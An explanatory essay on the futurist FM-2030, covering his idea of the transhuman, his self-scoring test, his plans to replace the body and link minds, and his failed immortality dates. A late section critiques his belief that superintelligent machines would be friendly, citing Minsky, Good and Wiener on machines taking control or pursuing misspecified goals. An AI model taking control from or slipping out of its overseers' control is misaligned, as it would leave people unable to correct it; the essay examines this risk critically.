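# FM-2030 on humans merging with intelligent machines and becoming posthuman

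## Who was FM-2030, and what did he mean by "transhuman"?

FM-2030 (1930–2000), who published most of his work as F. M. Esfandiary, was an Iranian-American novelist, teacher and futurist. From about 1970 he argued that the human being is a passing stage in evolution. He thought people would soon replace their biology with something more durable, spread beyond the Earth and stop dying. He called the first creatures to begin that change "transhumans", and the ones who would complete it "posthumans". Later transhumanists changed the meaning of "transhuman", so his definition is easy to get wrong.

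### From novels to forecasts

Esfandiary was born in Brussels, the son of an Iranian diplomat, and had lived in seventeen countries before he turned twelve, according to Alex Mar's *Man of the Future*. He played basketball for Iran at the 1948 London Olympics, studied in California, and worked for two years in the early 1950s for the United Nations commission on Palestine. Then he settled in New York to write.

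His three novels are about people caught between a traditional society and a modern one. Bidoun's *The Future Takes Forever*, an essay based on his archive, describes *The Day of Sacrifice* (1959) as part coming-of-age story and part spy thriller, set in the Iran of its day, and *The Beggar* (1965) as a harrowing tale of feudal life in an Arab village. *Identity Card* (1966), his last published novel, follows a man who grew up in the West and returns to Iran hoping to belong there. He cannot leave again without an identity card, which he loses, finds and loses once more, and he ends up dead in a gutter, anonymous. Esfandiary's first futurist book returns to the theme of identity, but in it the young modern person is glad to shed an inherited one.

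He began teaching at about the same time. The New York Public Library's guide to the *F. M. Esfandiary / FM-2030 papers* dates his teaching from 1969, when he gave a course on "a New Concept of Man" in the sociology department of the New School for Social Research in New York. By 1975 the New School listed the course under "futuristics". He later taught at UCLA Extension, the adult-education arm of the University of California, Los Angeles, and in the 1990s at Florida International University. He also ran planning workshops for clients including the Lockheed Corporation, a university department of plastic surgery and the accountants of California.

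FM-2030 published four works of non-fiction in these years. *Optimism One* (1970) attacked nostalgia, on the grounds that every past civilisation had rested on mass subjugation, and promised that technology would bring abundance and dissolve nations. *Up-Wingers* (1973) was a political manifesto. *Telespheres* (1977) described a postindustrial world in which services such as education and medicine reach people anywhere by telecommunication. The last, *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989), consists of twenty-five self-tests, or "monitors", each with a short commentary. He told the Los Angeles Times for its profile *Are You Ready?* (1989) that he chose this format because his students loved taking such tests.

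Max More, who helped to organise transhumanism as a movement in the 1990s, judged FM-2030 "more literary than academic", according to Mar, which seems fair. FM-2030 wrote in short declarative sentences with few commas, hoping to match what he called "the rhythm of electronics". The 1989 book has ten numbered reference notes for its twenty-five chapters.

He explained his name by saying that conventional names fix a person to ancestry and nationality, and that the years around 2030, when he would turn 100, would be "a magical time". Vice's *The Frozen Father of Modern Transhumanism* dates the change to 1970, but a magazine essay excerpted in Gizmodo's *Up-Wing Priorities (1981)* shows that he was still signing articles as Esfandiary in June 1981. According to Bidoun, his notebooks indicate that he settled on "FM-2030" in about 1985 and filed the paperwork in 1988.

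### Animal-human, post-animal, Up-Wing

He divided human evolution into two phases. In the terms that Mar quotes, people today are "animal-human", products of biological accident who did not choose their bodies or lifespans. They become "post-animal" once they start to alter that inheritance on purpose. The boundary between the phases thus depends less on any particular organ or device than on whether blind evolution or deliberate design shapes people.

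In *Optimism One* he turned this into a demand for rights. Kathryn Aegis (1998) reproduced the passage in *Re: Transhumanist Declaration*, a post to fellow transhumanists on a mailing list. He says that civil rights and self-determination are no longer enough, and that people now want "cosmic rights", including the rights to roam the universe, direct their own evolution and live forever. Until they overthrow death, he says, all of mankind is "proletarian". He seems to be borrowing deliberately from Marx, with death in place of the ruling class.

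By the 1989 book, FM-2030 was calling the later being the "posthuman", and where it lived mattered to him as well as what it was made of. He wrote that settling space would speed the change from "Earth-specific animal/human organisms to extraterrestrial posthumans". So he saw humans as limited in two ways, by their biology and by their confinement to one planet. Both limits also appear in his definition of the transhuman.

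FM-2030's politics follow from this view, because if the human condition is temporary, a party that only wants to manage it better is not ambitious enough. *Up-Wingers* makes this criticism of both the right and the left. According to a passage quoted in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, both want to keep an "evolutionary status quo" and make life more comfortable within it, while Up-Wingers accept "no human predicament as permanent". FM-2030 applied the distinction in the 1989 book. A progressive wants a better hospital, while an Up-Winger wants what comes after hospitals, which he took to be preventive medicine delivered by telecommunication. Similarly, electronic mail comes after the post office, and he thought no improvement to the post office could substitute for it.

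His Up-Wing agenda in that book has six main headings:

- physical immortality, which he put first because he considered all other human constraints "derivative" of death
- space colonisation
- telespheres
- shared parenting, together with "collaborative procreation" from screened sex cells
- an economy that aims to extend each life indefinitely, beyond mere survival
- direct electronic voting on issues, with no elected leaders at all

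He insisted that the items hang together and that nobody can advance far on one while neglecting the rest.

The fourth item is the most troubling. FM-2030 wanted people to decide jointly how many children the world could take, and to conceive them from the "healthiest" sex cells. Mar objects that he never worked out who would organise this or judge what counts as healthy. FM-2030's own system suggests a direct vote, but that makes things worse, because a majority would then decide who may pass on their genes, and he did not say what would protect the outvoted.

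FM-2030 held that no government, religion or corporate interest could any longer slow the acceleration of progress, and that conservatives who invested in computers and biotechnology were unwitting revolutionaries. He still saw a purpose for the Up-Wingers as a movement. He argued that people who support progress can add to it while those who resist waste their effort, and that an ideology helps to turn scattered hopes into one agenda. In practice the movement stayed small. According to Bidoun, admirers of the manifesto formed a group that disclaimed any wish to run for office. They held future festivals in a Los Angeles park, and he later took the name back for his consulting company. Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One* revived the label more than forty years later to describe a divide between future-minded people and traditionalists.

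### What a transhuman is

An Up-Winger, then, is someone with certain convictions. The final chapter of FM-2030's 1989 book contradicts, almost point by point, the many accounts that describe a transhuman as an Up-Winger who is a little further along. Mar, for example, writes that FM-2030 used "transhuman" for people working toward the post-animal state.

FM-2030 wrote there that transhumans are a new kind of being emerging from the breakthroughs of the late twentieth century, the "earliest manifestations of new evolutionary beings". In his view, they are no longer specifically human, because the premises of biological life on Earth, which had always defined humans, no longer fully apply to them. They do not necessarily have the most modern values or any commitment to speeding up evolution, and many do not know that they are a bridge to anything.

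FM-2030 compared transhumans to the first hominids who came down from the trees and began to look around. Those hominids had no plan to become human, and an observer could have identified them only by their traits and behaviour, not by their beliefs about their descendants. By the same reasoning, a devout traditionalist with an artificial heart valve and an electrode in her brain is some way toward being transhuman, while a lifelong Up-Winger with an unaltered body who has never left the planet may hardly be transhuman at all.

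The book contributes to the confusion. Its jacket copy describes transhumans as the people who will make a smooth transition into the coming age, which is a description of attitude. Its dedication greets "fellow transhumans everywhere", as if they were a group whose members could recognise one another. The chapter is still the better guide, because FM-2030 defines the term there and the book's scoring is consistent with his definition. A reader who scores 700 points or more across all twenty-five tests belongs among the "Up-Wingers" and "visionaries", but he never says that such a reader is a transhuman. He has a separate test for that, which can contribute at most 12 points to the 700.

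Transhumanists noticed the shift early. In April 1998, during a discussion of the Transhumanist Declaration, Aegis posted his definition and test, remarking that "we have moved away from the original definition" and that transhumanists were struggling toward a new way of identifying themselves. "Transhuman" had meant a condition that a person might have without knowing it, but it was coming to mean an outlook that a person adopts.

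The word "transhuman" is older than FM-2030. Dante coined an Italian verb, *trasumanar*, for passing beyond the human in Paradise, and Henry Cary's 1814 English translation rendered it as "transhuman change". The biologist Julian Huxley titled a 1957 essay "Transhumanism". The common claim that FM-2030 was teaching the idea of the transhuman by 1966 rests largely on later accounts, including his own. In 1989 he recalled, both in the book and to the Los Angeles Times, futurist seminars at the New School in the mid-1960s, but the New York Public Library dates the start of his teaching to 1969. The surviving course titles mention new concepts of "man" or "the human", so they do not establish when he first used the word "transhuman" in class.

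### Monitor 25

The last test in the book, "How Transhuman Are You?", has eleven yes-or-no questions worth twelve points, because the seventh has two parts. Anyone who scores higher than 7 is "a rare being", a forerunner of the posthumans FM-2030 expected later in the twenty-first century.

Dana, a hypothetical woman in 2026, is 34 and has type 1 diabetes. She wears a glucose sensor that sends its readings to an automated insulin pump, which adjusts her dose day and night. She carries a smartphone, and her parents conceived her by in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

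| Question, in brief | Points possible | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Implants, transplants, smart limbs or electronic monitors in the body | 1 | 1 |
| 2. A pacemaker, electrodes or other devices in the brain | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Major body reconstruction, such as a total face rejuvenation | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Body processes under continuous remote monitoring and regulation | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Portable telecommunication that links the wearer to people and services | 1 | 1 |
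| 6. Androgyny | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Reproduction only by new collaborative methods: (a) donating sex cells, (b) acting as a surrogate mother | 2 | 0 |
| 8. Conception by insemination, IVF, frozen embryo or similar means | 1 | 1 |
| 9. Freedom from ties of kinship, ethnicity and nationality | 1 | 0 |
| 10. Travel beyond the Earth on a space mission | 1 | 0 |
| 11. Having died and been resuscitated | 1 | 0 |
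| Total | 12 | 4 |

Dana scores four points, half of the eight she would need. A strict marker might give her three, because the fourth question covers moods, cycles and body temperature, and her pump regulates only one chemical in her blood.

Suppose she had also donated eggs, carried a child for another couple, survived a cardiac arrest and stopped thinking of herself as belonging to any family or nation. All four were possible for a woman in 1989. Her score would be 8, making her a forerunner of the posthumans, with no more technology in her body than before. An astronaut with an artificial hip and a phone would score 3, because every item has the same weight and leaving the planet counts as much as owning a phone.

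The test counts departures from the old pattern of human life, in which people were conceived through sex, kept the body they were born with, stayed on the Earth and died once. It works as a rough tally of these departures, and it matches the definition. A device counts whether it takes its owner past the normal human range or, like Dana's pump, replaces a failed organ. The departures don't have to be intentional, since Dana had no say in her own conception. The test leaves out lifespan and intelligence, the two things one would most expect a posthuman to have more of. The ninth question, which seems to reflect FM-2030's Up-Wing views, fits the definition less well, because being free of kinship and nationality is largely a matter of outlook, and by his own account outlook is not what makes someone transhuman.

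The fixed threshold of 7 has also become easier to reach as the technology has spread, whether or not anyone has come closer to being posthuman. When the Los Angeles Times profiled FM-2030 in January 1989, mobile phones were still unusual enough that the reporter opened by asking whether readers had one. Today almost every adult in a rich country would get a point on the fifth question. FM-2030 himself called the tests "not conclusive but suggestive".

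## How did he expect people to leave biology behind?

FM-2030 expected people to leave biology behind in four steps. First, surgeons would replace organs as they failed. People would then redesign healthy bodies, adding new senses and abilities, until a whole synthetic body became possible. Finally, they would transfer memory and intelligence out of the brain. He also expected people to link their minds directly. He gave dates by which ageing would no longer kill anyone.

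### From repair to a new body

He wanted all this more for freedom than for health. The web essay *radical optimism* reprints a passage of *Up-Wingers* in which he asks how free he can be when he chose neither his body nor his brain and cannot decide when he will die. He compares people who demand only political rights to a passenger who insists on a better cabin on a sinking ship. A twelve-foot fall or a pint of water in the lungs, he says, can kill him. Curing every disease would therefore not have satisfied him, because a healthy person would still have a fragile body she did not choose.

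The general idea came from others. In *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, Dunér (2025) found from FM-2030's papers that he had read D. S. Halacy's *Cyborg* (1965), which presents a human upgraded with implants, transplants and machinery as the next evolutionary step. FM-2030's own suggestions went well beyond repairing the body. Mar reports that in *Up-Wingers* he proposed tiny lasers, radars and sonars in the eyes to see through objects and over long distances, and antennas in the ears to pick up voices from anywhere on the planet or from space. He thought people might even want gills and wings.

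These proposals rest on an unusual view of where a person ends. "I am no longer my body," he wrote, and he called his organs "incidental to my existence". Yet in *Optimism One* he had said that a skyscraper made him feel "enormously extended", as if it were part of him. He seems to have thought that things belong to the self when they express human purposes, and that organs do not belong to it because nobody designed them.

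There is some evidence that people can come to feel that a device is part of them. Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Tissue-Integrated Bionic Knee Restores Versatile Legged Movement After Amputation*, tested a powered knee that surgeons anchor in the thigh bone and connect to the remaining muscles. The people who received the full system climbed stairs and stepped over obstacles better than users of more conventional setups, and they reported a stronger sense that the leg was their own. This evidence is limited because only two people received the full system, and both had lost a leg.

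Healthy people have also tried extra parts, though so far without surgery. Science Focus' *5 mind-blowing inventions turning humans into real-life cyborgs* describes a robotic third thumb that wearers control with sensors under their toes. All but four of the nearly 600 people who tried it could use it. But the thumb gives no sense of touch, so it is poorly suited to holding fragile things like eggs.

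The step from repair to redesign is harder than FM-2030 made it sound. Someone who has lost a leg may gain enough from an implant to justify an operation, while someone with two good legs runs the same surgical risks for much less gain. The sprinter Oscar Pistorius ran on carbon-fibre blades after losing his lower legs as a baby. Mar thinks asking a surgeon to remove working legs would be very different, and that most people don't want to. Some healthy people accept cosmetic surgery to get a body they prefer, but that doesn't show they would give up a working organ for a machine, as FM-2030 needed many people to do.

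The third step, which completes the second, is a "total prosthetic body" with no organic parts left to fail. He looked forward to this in Monitor 24 of the 1989 book. According to Bidoun, he thought that once surgeons could move a human brain into a new body, people would in effect be immortal, and that it hardly mattered whether the new body was human or robotic.

Replacing the rest of the body would not end aging, because the brain ages too. A ninety-year-old brain in a new body could still develop dementia or have a stroke. FM-2030 therefore needed either a way to keep brain tissue young or his fourth step, in which memory and intelligence no longer depend on the original brain.

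### "Nothing is artificial"

Many people object that this would be unnatural. According to Mar, FM-2030 answered that nothing is artificial, because humans are part of nature and so is whatever they make on Earth. On this view, a silicone part is as natural as an organic one. He also argued that the new body would be more human than the old one, because people would design it, whereas no one chose the body that evolution produced.

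The first part of this argument works against critics who reject an artificial kidney merely because people made it, since by the same reasoning they should also reject spectacles and dentures. But if everything is natural, we can no longer use the word to separate good things from bad ones. Nerve gas is natural in this sense, and so is a badly made heart valve that kills the patient. The argument removes one objection to replacements but doesn't settle any practical question about them.

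Cochlear implants illustrate this. They use electrodes to stimulate the hearing nerve directly, bypassing the damaged parts of the inner ear. According to *Restoring Hearing With Beams of Light*, the implants provide a kind of "electric hearing" that patients have to learn to use, though many people wrongly believe that they restore natural hearing. Patients often report at first that voices sound flat and robotic and that background noise drowns them out. A deaf person may still be very glad of the implant, but a person with good hearing would be foolish to swap, because they would hear worse, not because the electrodes are artificial.

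FM-2030 did not keep to his own argument either. Bidoun quotes him saying that if it is natural to die "then the hell with nature", and that people must rise above it. But people cannot rise above nature if everything they do is part of it. The two statements are easier to reconcile if he meant that being natural makes a thing neither better nor worse. That position is sensible, but it gives him no reason to call a synthetic body better.

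His claim that the new body would be more human depends on an ambiguity. "Human" can mean "made by humans", and in that sense a synthetic body is more human than a biological one. It can also mean "characteristic of human life", and critics have long disputed whether leaving the body behind is an advance in that sense. Pilsch (2017), in *Transhumanism*, cites the literary theorist Cary Wolfe, who objects to the old humanist idea that people become fully human by escaping their animal origins and their bodies. Wolfe thinks transhumanism intensifies that idea. Wolfe's description fits FM-2030 closely, since FM-2030 used "animal-human" for the condition he wanted people to outgrow.

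It is also unclear whether the person would survive the change. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's heart, then her limbs, then everything except her brain. Most people would say she is still there, with the same memories and character. Now suppose a machine reads her memories and builds a second mind from them while her brain goes on working. Two people now remember her childhood. They can't both be her, since one could die while the other lived, and the copy gives the original no obvious way to avoid death. If the machine had destroyed her brain while reading it, only the copy would remain, but it is hard to see how killing the original could turn the copy into her.

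Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should care about the continuation of our memories, intentions and character, and that strict identity is not important in itself. On his view, a good enough copy would be about as good as ordinary survival. This argument would help FM-2030, but FM-2030 wanted to change the mind too. In the passage that *radical optimism* reprints, the speaker dislikes his slow mind and his depressive, intolerant personality, and wants to be free of an "unwanted body personality brain". Some of that is ordinary self-improvement, but if the body, brain and personality all go, it is unclear who would be left to enjoy the freedom.

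### Joining minds

FM-2030's second reason for wanting to open up the body was loneliness. According to Mar's summary of *Up-Wingers*, he argued that psychologists had misunderstood the problem, because people are lonely as long as they are "separate biological entities". He proposed implanting small computers and electrodes so that people could enter one another's consciousness without words or gestures, and "merge and separate" whenever they liked. He later used the term "telehumans" for people whose brains and bodies are always connected to other brains and to machines.

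Having separate bodies is a weak explanation for loneliness. Everyone has a separate body, but only some people are lonely, and the same person can be lonely one year and content the next. Friendship, bereavement and moving to a new city must explain the difference. FM-2030 could reply that separateness is the underlying condition and the rest only makes it better or worse, but even then a friend might help a lonely person more than an implant would.

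Other people proposed similar links for different reasons. According to Dunér, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested at a symposium in 1963 that machines might bypass speech and hearing so that people could "plug in to each other intellectually". Price wanted a combined super-genius that would speed up invention. In *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, Turchin and Joslyn (1990) imagined humans joining through direct neural connections into "super-beings", as single cells once joined to form complex organisms. FM-2030's early version was distinctive because he wanted people to come and go, which the cells of an organism generally cannot do.

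Writers often confuse this proposal with two others, brain–computer interfaces and mind uploading. Mar, for instance, calls merging "related to" mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a mind from a brain into a computer. The three require very different things. Linking two brains passes signals between them, but each person's mind stays in its own brain. A brain–computer interface also leaves the person's mind in her own brain, and connects that brain to a machine that may have no mind. Uploading would have to capture everything about a brain that makes someone the person she is, and then run it on other hardware. Only uploading could get a mind out of a dying brain, so success with the other two would not by itself make anyone immortal.

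Experimenters have built very simple links between people. According to Digital Trends, the British engineer Kevin Warwick had a device with 100 electrodes implanted in the nerves of his arm, while his wife wore a less invasive one. When she tapped with her hand, he felt it in his own limb. *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) connected brains without surgery. Two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether a falling block needed turning. Electrodes on their scalps read each decision. A magnetic pulse to the head of a third person, who could not see where the block had to fit, then signalled it with a flash of light or no flash. Five groups of three played and were right about 81 per cent of the time.

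Each sender in that game passed on a yes or a no. The receiver got a signal and had to know what it meant, as he would with a tap on the shoulder. He did not share the sender's view of the screen or her mood. Merging may only require sending vastly more signals, but nobody has shown that.

If merging became possible, it would raise problems of consent and privacy. FM-2030's answer was to let people choose. The Up-Wingers' manifesto, which Mahmag's *FM2030- Esfandiari* (2006) reprints, promises each person control over "our own bodies, our own minds, our own emotions", and the merging minds he imagined could separate at will. Choice is a good principle, and it rules out forcing an implant on anyone.

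The idea of linking minds directly leaves a lot open. Suppose two friends link for an hour, and one of them knows a secret about her brother, who has not agreed to share it. Leaving the link would not make the other friend forget it. It is also unclear who decides to leave while the two minds are one. FM-2030 thought direct links would help by getting past people's inhibitions, but inhibitions also stop people from blurting out everything they think. A telehuman, who is always connected, seems to have lost the chance to be alone that he had promised in *Up-Wingers*. He would probably have said that people raised without shame or possessiveness would have little to hide, but even they might have reasons to keep their thoughts from an employer or a government.

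### What brain implants can do now

The most impressive brain–computer interfaces so far restore speech. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a 45-year-old man whose speech had become very hard to understand because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in his brain. When he tried to speak, a computer worked out the words from activity in the area that controls speech movements and read them aloud. The system had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and identified 97.5 per cent of the words he tried to say over more than eight months. He conversed at about 32 words a minute.

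In *A Streaming Brain-to-Voice Neuroprosthesis to Restore Naturalistic Communication*, Littlejohn, Cho and colleagues (2025) worked on shortening the delay between thought and sound. Their participant was a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke, and the synthetic voice began while she was still attempting the sentence. She produced about 47 words a minute from a vocabulary of roughly a thousand, compared with around 150 words a minute in ordinary conversation.

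Other implants let paralysed people operate a computer. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, said in September 2025 that twelve people worldwide had received its device and used it to control computers and other equipment by thought.

These results are remarkable, and they can let people talk to their families again. In FM-2030's scheme they still belong to the first step, because they restore something that illness or injury took away. The speech systems transmit what a person is trying to say by picking up the commands her brain sends to her lips, tongue and throat, which is much less than "mind reading" suggests. A telehuman would need a link that transmitted whatever she was thinking and feeling and also carried signals into her brain.

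### The dates for immortality

Over the years, FM-2030 gave several different dates for the end of death. In the early 1970s, according to Mar, he said it was thirty or forty years away. In a 1981 magazine essay excerpted by Gizmodo, he wrote that around 2010 life expectancy would be "indefinite", disease and disability would not exist, and death would be "rare and accidental – but not permanent". He added that by then people would hardly think this marvellous.

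In 1989 he told the broadcaster Larry King that anyone alive in 2010 would have a "very good chance" of being alive in 2030, and that anyone alive in 2030 would have an "excellent chance" of coasting to immortality. This date was twenty years later than the one he had given eight years before, and he now gave odds instead of a flat prediction. But he did not become steadily more cautious. Bidoun quotes a lecture on the "longevity revolution" of the 1980s in which he called it "an absolute guarantee" that people still around in fifty years would live forever.

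The 1981 forecast failed completely. More than fifty million people died in 2010, nearly all permanently and most from disease. The United Nations put world life expectancy at 73.3 years in 2024. The first half of the 1989 forecast looks much better, but it needed no breakthrough, since most people alive in 2010 could already expect to live another twenty years. Only the second half is a real prediction about ageing, and it can't be checked until 2030.

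"Coasting" means that a person's remaining life expectancy stays the same as they age. If a woman of 60 can expect to live another 25 years, she would normally have about 24 left at 61. To coast, she must still have 25 left at 61 and every year after that, so medicine must add a full year to her remaining life expectancy each year. World life expectancy at birth rose by 8.4 years between 1995 and 2024, by the United Nations' figures, or about three and a half months per year. Much of that gain came from saving children and younger adults, which doesn't extend the remaining life of a woman who is already 60.

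Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, found that gains in life expectancy slowed from 1990 to 2019 in the longest-lived populations and the United States. They concluded that no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100 this century, unless someone finds a way to slow ageing itself.

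FM-2030 was betting on that exception, so past trends cannot refute him. Researchers have extended lifespan to some extent in animals. In *Rapamycin Fed Late in Life Extends Lifespan in Genetically Heterogeneous Mice*, Harrison, Strong and colleagues (2009) gave an immune-suppressing drug to mice that were already old. The age by which nine in ten had died rose 14 per cent in females and 9 per cent in males. A gain of that size in people would be wonderful, but they would still be mortal.

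Pilsch recounts that in 2005 the biologist Aubrey de Grey said technology allowing people to live for a thousand years might be less than twenty-five years from general availability, which also points to about 2030. Four years before that date, no treatment available to patients comes close to extending life that far.

FM-2030 died of pancreatic cancer in July 2000, aged 69, before any of his deadlines had arrived. Boston (2020), a friend who had known him since the age of ten, has no doubt in *Why I wanted to Reawaken FM-2030’s Vision of the Future* that he "deeply wanted to live forever". FM-2030 had campaigned for years for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. But Mar writes that he had not believed his illness was terminal and had made no arrangements for his own body. It reached the Alcor cryonics foundation in Arizona about thirty hours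 after his death, where surgeons kept only his head.

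## What part did he give to intelligent machines, and why did he expect them to be friendly?

FM-2030 counted robots, supercomputers and "ultraintelligent systems" among the industries that would extend life indefinitely. He also expected machines to take over the world's routine work and to help people think. In nearly all of these passages, machines are tools or assistants. He expected them to become cleverer than people around 2020, but he wrote only a few sentences about whether they might then have purposes of their own. His confidence that they would be friendly seems to have come from a belief that cleverer beings have less reason to fight.

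### Tools and helpers

Most of these machines are part of the networked world of telespheres. In the 1989 book, FM-2030 imagined a sensor on a patient's body that would call for help before she noticed anything wrong. He thought nobody would commute to an office full of computers, and he compared such a commute to carrying your computer to the data bank every time you want to look something up. He also expected machines to get easier to use as they got more complex, until people talked to them in everyday language, so the new technology would leave nobody behind.

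He also expected machines to do most clerical, secretarial, administrative and managerial work "in a few years", while people kept the jobs that need imagination. Ultraintelligent machines connected to remote sensors would monitor the air and water of the whole planet. They might determine, for instance, whether garbage dumped at sea pollutes it or feeds the fish. He thought that once computers could simulate the climate in detail, people would move from forecasting the weather to choosing it.

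He also wanted machines to help with memory. He imagined a wearable recorder that would capture conversations and events so that its owner could play them back and study them. He argued that after a week people remember about 10 per cent of what they read and 20 per cent of what they hear. Trainers have repeated those figures for decades without a convincing study to support them. People do forget, though, and they also edit their memories to suit themselves, which was his other reason for wanting the recorder.

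FM-2030 also expected computers to weaken bosses and governments. He pointed out that workers could now look up production figures that only managers used to see, and he concluded that they would need less managing. He expected electronic voting to weaken elected leaders too.

All these machines extend the people who use them. In the passage of *Optimism One* that Mar quotes, FM-2030 felt that a skyscraper was part of himself. He also describes a giant jet engine that exhilarated him because he felt that its power came out of him, "its human creator", although he had not built it. If a machine is part of you, you have no more reason to ask whether it is friendly than whether your arm is.

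*Up-Wingers* has a chapter on a "cybernated" economy, in which computers run production. According to William Danks's review in Reason, *Optimism One; Up-Wingers*, FM-2030 thought automation would take the world beyond both capitalism and socialism, and he wanted a United Nations council to plan it. Danks objected that computers would help the state do the wrong things more effectively. He was a libertarian and disliked planning, but his point applies to any owner, because a tool that makes people more powerful also lets them do more harm. The passages that Danks and Mar quote from the 1970s books contain nothing about machines with purposes of their own.

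### "Pets"

In the chapter on intelligence in his 1989 book, FM-2030 wrote that smart machines were already creating smarter ones, and that around 2020 they would think better than the humans of his day "in every way". He predicted that people who did not upgrade their own intelligence would be obsolete in thirty or forty years. The machines might then "decide to keep us as pets", a remark he credited to Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research. He mentioned "alarmists" who fear that machines may "take over", but said his main worry was how much longer "semi-intelligent" people in government and industry would keep making a mess of things.

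It is a good joke, but the terrible messes people in power have made don't make machines safe. When *Life* magazine printed Minsky's remark in 1970, it began with "if we're lucky" and described the best that people could hope for once computers had control. Minsky later complained that the article misquoted him. FM-2030 left out "if we're lucky" and used the remark to urge his readers to improve themselves.

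His use of the word "ultraintelligent" may have made the problem look smaller. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. FM-2030 used the word for almost any kind of AI. One of his self-tests gives two points to a reader whose workplace has "ultraintelligent (AI) capabilities", in a list that also includes word processing and fax. Because the same word covered a program in a 1989 office and a mind superior to everyone's, readers who were comfortable with the program could easily feel comfortable about the superior mind too.

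His more serious answer was that people would keep up. People and smart machines were "merging", he wrote, through intelligent limbs and pacemakers. The merging would have to be fast. According to the Time magazine essay *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, computer power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946, while raw human intelligence changed slowly, if at all. At that rate computers would become about 7,500 times more powerful between 1989 and 2020, but an intelligent pacemaker does not make its owner think any faster.

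### From intelligence to cooperation

FM-2030 never explained in one place why he expected superior machines to be friendly. The argument below is reconstructed from his chapters on competition, emotion and intelligence, and he did not put the steps in this order.

1. Emotions are "low-grade intelligence", responses that evolved to keep fragile organisms alive.
2. Aggression, territoriality and competition are relics of that condition. They once protected the tribe, but in a world with nuclear weapons they could kill everyone.
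3. Intelligence is the ability to learn, correct mistakes and discard whatever is out of date.
4. Beings that become more intelligent and more secure will therefore discard aggression and cooperate.

He came closest to applying this to machines when he wrote about aliens. He supposed that any visitors able to cross interstellar space would be "non-biological". He reasoned that they would have no reason to dominate or harm people, because Earth has nothing they could not get for themselves. He hoped they would give humanity "a mighty boost forward", and perhaps end ageing and death overnight.

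But if people have nothing the visitors need, the visitors have no reason to help either. FM-2030's argument requires them to be kind as well as clever, and his theory of emotion makes kindness hard to explain. He called love "pragmatic" and "self-serving", and said that a child loves its mother because its survival depends on her. By that reasoning, a machine that could survive without people would have no reason to love them.

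The third premise does not lead to the fourth. Learning from mistakes makes someone better at whatever they are trying to do, so a burglar who studies his failures becomes a better burglar. FM-2030's own example weakens his argument. He observed that hot-tempered people shout at their spouses but rarely at their bosses, because they are intelligent enough to know that the boss can fire them. He meant that they could behave better at home if they used their intelligence there. But in his example intelligence restrains people only when the other person has power over them, and people might have very little power over machines that could outthink them.

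He also built some of his own values into the word "intelligence". His intelligence test gives no points to a reader who supports the death penalty or opposes pornography. If being intelligent includes having tolerant and peaceful opinions, then intelligent beings are peaceful by definition. But a machine could be better than everyone at science and strategy without being intelligent in his sense.

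FM-2030 had a stronger argument when he said that cooperation is beneficial. Laboratories racing to cure the same disease waste money repeating each other's experiments, and they would probably find a cure sooner if they shared their results. Clever beings therefore have a reason to cooperate with others who have something to offer, but we can infer little from this about how they would treat anyone who doesn't.

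In his chapter on ecology, he called it a waste of time to save endangered species, partly because their habitats are shrinking anyway. People shrink those habitats because they want the land, not because they hate the animals. Yet in the same chapter he felt sorry for gazelles and proposed retraining lions to stop eating meat. So his attitude to less intelligent creatures ranged from indifference to a plan for redesigning their lives without asking them, and people might not want intelligent machines to treat them in either way.

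### What others had already warned about

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote in 1949 that machines would do what we ask them to and not what we ought to ask. FM-2030 probably never saw that essay. Wiener wrote it for the New York Times, but it "never saw the light of day", according to BeyondTHC, which reposts part of a later Times article about it. However, Wiener made the same point in *Science* in 1960, writing that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they "really desire".

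Wiener's warning applies even to machines that aren't hostile, so FM-2030's premises about aggression don't address it. FM-2030 imagined a Department of Climate Regulation that promises five days of sunshine for a holiday. A machine could deliver exactly that and leave farmers in the next valley without rain. He knew about such side effects, since he mentioned that weather modification in the United States had affected Canada. He thought countries should solve the problem by working together. That would help, but whoever instructed the machine would still have to take the farmers into account.

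Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". FM-2030 promised the benefits without this condition. Minsky, in his 1966 article *Artificial Intelligence*, thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop, and he left open whether people could keep control of them. Both men expected as much of machines as FM-2030 did, but neither took control of them for granted.

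Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, described a milder worry, that computers' neat, clean decisions would tempt people to stop making important moral and social decisions themselves. FM-2030's politics would make this more tempting. He wanted citizens to vote directly on every issue and to have plenty of leisure, and many would surely ask a machine how to vote.

The best reply FM-2030 could make is that machines did not evolve by fighting for food or mates, so they need not be afraid, jealous or vengeful. This is a good reason not to assume that intelligent machines will hate us or want to rule us as a human tyrant would. But that history does not make them care about people, and a machine without anger can still do harm by carrying out a badly chosen instruction.

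Today's AI systems are also less free of the human past than this reply suggests. Companies train them on human writing, which contains plenty of rivalry and revenge as well as kindness. The companies compete, which FM-2030 considered a wasteful habit left over from our primate ancestors, and they keep the versions that perform well and sell. The machines won't necessarily turn out aggressive as a result, but their makers have to work at making them friendly, and FM-2030 did not explain how to do that.

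### The forecasts in 2026

FM-2030's record is much better on networks than on what he thought networks would do to society.

| Forecast in the 1989 book | His date | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People bank, shop, study and send mail electronically | Coming years | Routine for billions of people |
| Everyone carries a two-way connection | "Soon" | Most people own a mobile phone |
| People talk to computers in everyday language | "Soon" | Routine, but it took more than thirty years |
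| Machines do most office and managerial work | "In a few years" | They do a growing share, but people still hold the jobs |
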